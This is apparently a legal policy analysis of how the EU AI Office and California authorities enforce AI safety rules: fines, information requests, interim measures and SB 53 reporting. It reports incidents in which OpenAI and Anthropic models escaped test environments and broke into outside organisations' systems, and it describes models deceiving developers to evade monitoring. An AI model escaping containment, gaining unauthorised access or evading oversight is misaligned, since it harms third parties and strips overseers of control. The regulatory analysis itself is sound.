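Point (c) of Article 93, which covers restricting or withdrawing a model, does not explicitly require an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model without evaluating it, but would require an evaluation before the Commission could order another week of testing. The Commission could work around this by restricting the model until the provider finished the test. The provider would probably argue that such a severe measure needs at least as much evidence as a mild one, and a court might well agree.

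Commitments are a less confrontational route. In a structured dialogue about measures, a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to mitigate a risk, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, the developer might agree to complete the two weeks and block questions about biology in the meantime. This route requires the developer to make an offer that the Commission accepts.

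### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission act more quickly than it could through an evaluation. In cases that are urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

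The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The implementing regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that could end in a fine. Neither clearly covers an order to keep a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that an implementing regulation cannot extend the powers in the law it implements, and asked the Commission to delete the interim measures provision.

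The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 5(3) only describes how it may do so in an emergency. The regulation's recitals give this some support, because they say that opening proceedings should not affect the Commission's ability to request measures beforehand. But the regulation does not cite Article 93 as a basis, and Article 93 does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing rules.

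The legal basis also affects whether the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the order. The Act allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would therefore be safer basing an urgent order on Article 93 as well. Otherwise, a provider could challenge both the order and any fine for disobeying it.

CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) does not give the provider a right to be heard. This omission may matter less than it seems because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, the Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, and the Commission cannot remove those rights by leaving them out of an implementing regulation.

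Uuk supported interim measures because many other companies build on a single model, so a failure can spread quickly. Uuk also criticised a rule, kept in the final text, that lets the Commission order these measures only before it opens proceedings. After that, it would have to rely on Article 93, even though it might have stronger evidence by then.

### Fines

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this cap to four kinds of conduct, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

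- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, which include Article 55
- failing to answer an information request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is no lower for refusing information or access than for other violations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) wrongly puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The mistake probably comes from Article 99, which has a separate scale of fines for AI systems.

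Refusing to produce records carries the same maximum fine as the breach they would prove, and the Commission could pursue both. If the maximum were 3% for the breach but 1% for refusing, a company might prefer to refuse.

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a provider earning €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its annual turnover. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not provide for fines on executives or other individuals.

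### From a request to a court judgment

If the sample developer, a signatory of the Code, releases its model in October 2026 after three days of outside testing, a case could go as follows.

1. The AI Office sees that the Model Report does not give the length of the test. The Commission sends an information request. The company supplies the dates but withholds messages in which managers discussed a rival's launch.
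2. The Office consults the Board and the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. Independent experts get past the safeguards within an hour.
3. The Office opens a structured dialogue. The company offers to add a warning for users, and the Commission rejects this as inadequate. It then requests stronger safeguards under Article 93 and a restriction on the model until they are in place.
4. The Commission opens proceedings for a fine and sends its preliminary findings. It accuses the company of failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, and of giving an incomplete answer to the information request.
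5. The company receives access to the file and submits its defence.
6. The Commission closes the proceedings or imposes a fine.
7. The company challenges the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The main charge in step 4 concerns Article 55. The broken promise would be useful evidence, because the company itself had considered two weeks necessary. The Commission would still have to show that three days did not meet the Act's requirements. The charge about the incomplete answer might be easier to prove if the Commission obtained the missing messages.

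The Commission can use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings, so a company may spend months answering requests without a formal case against it. The Commission's regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish any of its own steps.

The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The written answer may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence. BSA asked for a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but the final text includes neither.

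To prepare its defence, the company can see every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not show it to the company. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor at any point up to three years after the investigation. Neither the company nor these outsiders can see internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel, unless the Commission needs to disclose them to prove the infringement.

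These restrictions also protect other companies, whose trade secrets may be in the file. But CCIA Europe worried that the rules would expose source code and other sensitive material. If the Commission rejects a company's claim that information is confidential, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must wait at least another week before releasing the information.

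The Commission has five years after a violation to impose a fine. If the violation is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. They restart if the Commission requests information or access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time the period is paused for court proceedings. If the violation in the sample case ended in October 2026 and the Commission sent an information request in June 2028, it would have until June 2033. Further steps could extend this, but not beyond October 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, which can also be extended.

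The Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, the company breaks a binding commitment, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

### Stronger powers over AI systems than over models

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems built on them, such as chatbots. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and gave the Office powers over these systems that it does not have over the models.

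| Power | AI systems supervised by the AI Office | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises and copy records | Yes | Not provided |
| Ask staff for explanations during an inspection | Yes | Not provided |
| Order a company to keep documents | Yes | Not provided |
| Impose periodic penalties until a company complies | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Mentioned, but with no grounds or maximum |
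| Fine a company for breaking a binding commitment | Expressly provided | Not listed in Article 101 |
| Publish decisions | Required | Not required |

Periodic penalties would be particularly useful against a company that delays. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention them, but neither specifies when the Commission may impose them on model providers or how large they may be. Uuk pointed out this gap in April and asked the Commission to fix it, but it remains in the final regulation. A company that stalls for six months therefore risks a one-off fine but probably not daily penalties.

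The AI Office might get some of the missing evidence by inspecting a provider's chatbot. The European Parliament and Council allowed it to use information from such inspections for the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the rules for models. Officials examining how a company runs its chatbot could find messages about a shortened test of the underlying model. But they would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and the company could object if the Office used its powers over AI systems to avoid the limits on its powers over models. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so the Office has fewer reasons to inspect for now.

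Uuk recommended that the Commission publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, but the final regulation does not require this. The Commission could therefore evaluate a model, find its safeguards weak and settle the matter through commitments without telling the public what it found.

### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest precedent because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest companies. The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the cap for AI models. The law also has explicit rules on periodic penalties.

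The DSA's duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously, because companies saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings.

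In July 2026, nearly three years after the duties began, the Commission found failings in how AliExpress dealt with traders selling illegal products. It ordered the company to submit an action plan by 20 October and could impose periodic penalties if the company did not comply, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

A similar pace would be a bigger problem for AI models, because developers often replace their most capable models within months. A decision after three years might concern a model that nobody uses any more, whereas a marketplace is usually still running when the Commission decides, so an order can improve it.

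### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 111, which sets this deadline, but left the date alone. Until then, the Commission would struggle to fine a provider if one of these older models doesn't meet Article 55, even if the model is still widely used.

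It is less clear whether the Commission can fine providers of newer models for breaking the rules in the year before it gained the power to impose fines. The five-year limitation period would allow it to look back at that year, but a provider would probably object to a fine for conduct that ended before Article 101 took effect. The Commission would have a stronger case if the infringement continued after 2 August 2026, for example because the model was still on the market and the provider had never properly assessed its risks.

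## The first EU information requests, August to November 2026

The European Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent information requests to selected model providers. In the autumn it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those two cases have led to a dispute about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models.

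### The requests of 24 August

The exact date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave a consistent account in an interview with the Brussels news site Euractiv, published on 26 August as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

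Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

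The question about outside evaluators is the most likely to reveal the broken commitment in the sample case. But the answer would be conclusive only if the AI Office asked how much time the evaluators had for testing.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some later accounts, including *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), apply the figure of 30 to all the August requests. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, applies it only to the copyright requests and gives no number for the safety requests.

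The two sets of questions probably overlapped. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the AI Office expects every provider to have checked whether its model is a general-purpose or systemic-risk model, prepared its documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

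Virkkunen explained that some providers did not receive a request in August because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal exchanges with the AI Office. The Office therefore seems to have chosen companies it knew little about, and a company could avoid a formal letter, at least for a while, by talking to officials. Receiving a request did not mean that the Commission suspected a company of anything. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests.

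### What a "simple request" is

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. Under both, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to either, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it asked by decision.

The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, and Christoph writes that providers that fail to respond face fines. On that reading, a company that ignored its letter in August already risked a fine. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission would send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

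The two accounts are compatible if the Commission has the power to fine a company immediately but prefers to warn it first. A warning would also help in court, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a company that had ignored two letters could hardly claim to have overlooked them. A misleading answer is riskier for the company than silence, because nothing in Euractiv's account suggests that the Commission would have to ask again before fining the company for it.

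### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI case is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither company had planned for its models to attack anyone outside the test.

These incidents raise a different question for the AI Office than the sample commitment on biological weapons does. Nobody has publicly shown that either company broke a specific promise in its safety framework, so the Office has to find out whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of a model escaping during a test and whether their precautions were good enough. Because both companies signed the Code, their frameworks must cover loss of control.

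Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. Neither account specifies what was missing. The Office later asked about every similar incident and the changes each company had made since, which suggests that the voluntary documents lacked this information. A company that volunteers a report on one well-known incident has no obvious reason to list the others.

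### From close contact to formal questions

In early September, the Commission said only that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not confirm whether either had received a formal request. On 11 September, after researchers had published evidence of another attack by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

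About four weeks later, Virkkunen named the two companies in an interview, saying that the Commission had demanded information from both. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the interview on 9 October. Bot Mutiny says the naming took place in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, points out that Virkkunen did not name any company there. In the speech, Virkkunen said only that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

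In opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, which bears directly on what went wrong in July.

The dates when OpenAI and Anthropic received their letters are harder to establish. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that dates the requests to October, but Virkkunen was already speaking of them on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that the panel had contributed questions to the requests since 9 October. The AI Office therefore probably wrote to each company at least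 twice, once by 9 October and again between then and late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report by the news outlet Rapporteur that also describes the later questions as a request for additional information.

In the follow-up, the AI Office asked the companies about:

- all instances in which their models had breached containment
- whether these incidents had affected the EU
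- what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The request for all instances is the most demanding. If researchers or journalists later discover an escape that a company knew about but omitted, the Commission could accuse the company of giving an incomplete answer. That would be easier to prove than a failure to assess a systemic risk, because the Commission would need only the answer and evidence of what the company knew.

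The AI Office can partly check the answers on monitoring against documents it already has. Signatories of the Code must mention in their Model Reports if a model's reasoning has become harder for humans to read. If a company admitted in November that it was struggling to monitor a model but had not mentioned this in its Model Report, officials would have good reason to ask why.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

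The dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

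Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

1. The Act excludes testing that takes place before a model's release.
2. The incidents happened during such testing.
3. A model does not enter the market or go into service by escaping.
4. The Act therefore did not apply to the models involved, and the companies cannot have breached it.

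The Act's definitions strongly support the third premise. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. Scannell said it was "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent had been put into service, and that the law "never envisaged" such escapes.

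Whether the second premise holds depends on the model. OpenAI said that it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which favours the company. But the exclusion ends when a company releases a model, so it would not cover any other model involved that was already on the EU market, even if OpenAI was testing it at the time. The Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the premise holds for each model.

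The Commission accepts that it cannot supervise ordinary testing. An official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

1. The exclusion protects testing, and not everything that happens while a test is running.
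2. A model that has left its test environment is no longer only being tested.
3. If it then affects the EU market, the Act applies to it.

The first two premises are reasonable. Breaking into a stranger's servers was not part of either company's test, and the exception for real-world testing suggests that lawmakers had controlled settings in mind when they wrote the exclusion. But the exception itself probably doesn't help the Commission, because an accidental escape doesn't meet the Act's definition of real-world testing. The Act defines it as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system conforms with the rules.

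The third premise is the weakest. The duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing a model on the market, which is different from the model having an effect on the market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a good argument for having a law that covers escaped models, but it doesn't show that the AI Act covers them.

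The Commission has a better argument, which works even if an escaped model does not count as a released one. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because the risks it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate include those that arise while a model is being developed, as well as those from its release and use. The Act's recital on serious incidents also mentions harm caused by a model's development. Lawmakers evidently considered dangers that arise before release, even if they did not foresee these incidents.

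A company could answer that Article 55 covers a model's development only if the company later releases the model. On that view, a model that never reaches the market is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so the Act does not require anyone to assess its risks. The Commission would then have to connect the escape to a released model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their most capable models in the EU. If a company had tested one of those models in the same poorly secured environment, the escape would be evidence that it had not mitigated the risks of developing the released model either.

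These arguments matter more for fines than for information requests. To send a request, the Commission only has to show that the information is necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Details of an unreleased model's escape could meet that condition if they also reveal how the company handles its released models. The requests may therefore be lawful even if Scannell is right that the Commission cannot fine anyone for the escapes.

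The timing is also a problem for the Commission, because both companies had disclosed the breaches before it gained the power to impose fines. Its case would be stronger if the failure to assess the risk continued into August, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed. If a company answered that it had changed very little, that would help show that the failure continued. A long list of changes could help the company argue that the failure had ended, but it might also suggest that the earlier precautions were poor.

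If the narrower reading prevails, a developer could run an unreleased dangerous model internally for months without any enforceable duty to control it. The Code's commitments would still cover the model, but they are voluntary. Under the broader reading, a company that fears a fine whenever a test goes wrong may do less of the testing needed to find dangerous abilities, or be slower to admit a failure. A rule that punished concealment and poor containment, but not the discovery of a dangerous ability, would avoid most of that problem.

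Legal scholars who have written about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach disagree on the same point. Herbosch, who concluded with Bastians that OpenAI did have to report it, is a member of the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission. The panel can advise on risks, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 2(8), and only if a case reaches it.

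### The Scientific Panel's contribution

According to Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts warned Virkkunen at the special meeting on 9 October that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They were also concerned that many incidents may go unreported, and said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

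The concern about unreported incidents probably had a direct effect, since the AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for all cases in which a model had breached containment. Panel members helped write the questions. The panel has a formal route for obtaining information from providers. A request goes through a rapporteur and needs authorisation from at least one third of the members (20 of 60), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission says only that the panel "contributed questions", so the experts may have helped without using this route.

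The experts help because officials who do not know how a laboratory isolates its models may accept a vague answer, while an expert can ask about the specific point where isolation tends to fail. The experts can influence the questions, but this gives them no power over what the Commission does with the answers.

On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the subjects it needed scientific advice on. The panel then discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert about any model. An alert would have given the AI Office a clearer basis for conducting its own evaluation of a model.

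### The open letter to EU leaders

In November, three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models had gained dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks, and that AI systems had already attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

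The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU should therefore be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in an evaluation.

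The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had escaped, but the companies hold nearly all the records that could confirm their answers. If the AI Office knows only about incidents that a company or an outside victim has noticed, it may not be able to tell whether an answer is complete.

The case for moving quickly to an evaluation is less clear. Testing a model could show how readily it looks for a way out of its environment and how good it is at finding one. It would not show how OpenAI or Anthropic had secured their tests in July, why nobody stopped the models sooner, or who had approved the arrangements. Logs and internal messages would be better evidence of those things, and the AI Office can request them under Article 91 without evaluating a model.

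The Commission has a stronger reason to evaluate a model if it wants to change what a company does now. Article 93 appears to require an evaluation before the Commission can order safety mitigations, so information requests alone could give it enough evidence for a fine and still leave it unable to order better safeguards. The signatories' ladder fits the aim of changing a company's current conduct.

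The European Council cannot carry out the letter's main demand, because the AI Act lets only the Commission supervise these models. Its members could still influence the outcome by supporting the Commission if the US government objected to a case against American companies, and by agreeing to more money for the AI Office.

### Powers not publicly used by early December

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, but the Commission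 had not opened formal proceedings.

By then, the Commission had not publicly:

- demanded access to a model or evaluated one under Article 92
- asked a provider to reduce a risk, or restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model, under Article 93
- made a provider's commitments binding
- ordered interim measures
- found that a provider had broken the Act, or imposed a fine.

The Commission may have taken some earlier steps in private. For instance, it does not have to announce that it has invited a company to a structured dialogue or requested access to a model. The spokesperson's statement makes this unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not cover other providers.

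By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. These tests were not an official evaluation, since ENISA is separate from the AI Office and companies can give it access voluntarily. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before the Commission's powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

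The AI Office would have to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model itself. The Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of that meeting does not mention a proposed evaluation. The Board's next meeting should be in early March 2027, so the Office would have to consult it between meetings to start an evaluation sooner.

Opening proceedings would bring the Commission closer to imposing a fine, but it could then no longer order interim measures over the same conduct, even if another model escaped in January.

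## California: reports to an emergency agency, enforcement by the Attorney General

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, including one that a company only tests or uses internally. California officials therefore do not have to settle whether a model was on the market when it escaped. But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In November 2026, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the breach under older, more general laws.

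### What developers publish

Besides publishing their safety framework, large frontier developers must review it at least once a year. Every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

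A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to follow its framework.

Companies can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

In the sample case, the developer would have to mention its outside testers. But the California Legislature did not define "extent", and a company could argue that it was enough to name the testers and describe their task, without disclosing that they had three days to do it.

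"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company that uses a powerful model only internally therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Information about the risks of such a model goes to OES, the state's emergency agency.

### What developers report, and when

| Document | Who must provide it | Recipient | Deadline |
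|---|---|---|---|
| Changed safety framework, with a justification | Large frontier developers | Public | 30 days after a material change |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Public | By deployment |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | OES, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |
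| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the risk |

The summaries of risk from internal use could be the most valuable filings, because they concern models that nobody outside the company can examine. A developer can choose any reasonable schedule for sending them by notifying OES in writing. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send. However, its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and a developer that promised quarterly assessments in its framework would break the law by skipping one.

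The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. The objection is fair if OES only stores them. But an official who compared successive summaries could see when a company had changed its assessment of a risk.

### When an incident counts

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

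1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

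The first three categories require actual harm. If someone stole a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, whereas a signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report it.

Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. That leaves the fourth category, which involves deceiving the developer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, but escaping through a security flaw does not necessarily involve deception. The state's conclusion is therefore a plausible reading of the law. Under that reading, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents without having to tell OES.

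Lawmakers chose this narrow definition late in the process. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, amendments had limited some categories of incident to cases that actually result in harm.

The report can be short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it states whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas the EU Code requires regular updates and a final report.

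### Three agencies with separate jobs

OES receives the confidential filings through a portal on the website of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public can also use the portal to report incidents. OES must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

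OES can also adopt regulations, but only to recognise federal rules on incident reporting that are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead. If it broke them, it would also violate SB 53.

The Attorney General sues for penalties and receives reports from employees. From 2027, the office must also publish yearly statistics on those reports. The Department of Technology recommends who the law should cover but does not check individual companies. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model meets the definitions. That would be hard now because the main test is how much computing power a company used for training, which only the company knows precisely.

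This division of work could keep evidence from the Attorney General, who can go to court but does not automatically receive the filings sent to OES. OES itself cannot punish anyone. SB 53 expressly lets OES share incident reports with other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use. OES must restrict access to those summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". The Attorney General's lawyers could argue that they qualify when they suspect a violation, but they might not know that a worrying summary exists.

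### Powers missing from SB 53

SB 53 does not give any agency the power to:

- approve or reject a safety framework
- inspect or test a model
- demand a developer's internal records
- delay, restrict or stop a release.

If an incident report is vague, OES can ask the company for details, but SB 53 does not oblige the company to answer. The law also does not expressly allow any agency to see the unredacted text of a published document. However, companies must keep that text for five years, so an investigator with other powers could still obtain it.

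The law follows an approach that the Governor's expert working group called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. SB 53 mostly covers the trust part, and its text contains little verification beyond requiring companies to write things down and making false statements punishable. The report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

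### The Attorney General's subpoenas

SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, so the Attorney General can use general investigative powers alongside it. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, issue subpoenas before anyone has filed a lawsuit. If the recipient refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance.

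In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the end of that month, he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta told an audience that the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

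In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, Bonta says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, but admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

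These are one side's allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged "constructively" with the office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Still, the episode shows how an investigation can stall. The EU's AI Office also asked OpenAI about all such incidents, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer, whereas Bonta would first have to persuade a judge to enforce the subpoena.

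### What the lawsuit can achieve

The complaint's title page cites a statute on public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community, and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The title page does not cite SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards.

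Under these older laws, unlike SB 53, a court can order a company to change its conduct. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the risky activities, as well as pay. In principle, the Attorney General could also use the Unfair Competition Law to seek an order against a developer that had broken its framework, since a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful practice.

| Power | Under SB 53 | Under the Attorney General's general powers |
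|---|---|---|
| Approve a safety framework | No | No |
| Obtain internal records | No | Yes, by subpoena, with a court's help if the company resists |
| Test a model | No | Perhaps, if a court orders access during a lawsuit |
| Restrict a model or stop a release | No | Only by persuading a court to order it |

The general powers therefore fill much of the gap once the Attorney General has a reason to investigate, but they work less well for routine supervision. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and told OpenAI. When a developer shortens a safety test, there is no outside victim to notice. Without a tip from an employee or a careless sentence in a system card, the Attorney General would have little reason to ask for the test records.

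The general laws may also require stronger proof than SB 53. To win a nuisance case, Bonta must show that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public. Under SB 53, he would only need to show that a company had promised two weeks of testing but allowed three days.

By early December 2026, the Attorney General had not publicly obtained a penalty under SB 53. In February, watchdog groups accused OpenAI of violating the law, which OpenAI denied (Fortune, 2026). Watchdog groups accused it again in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

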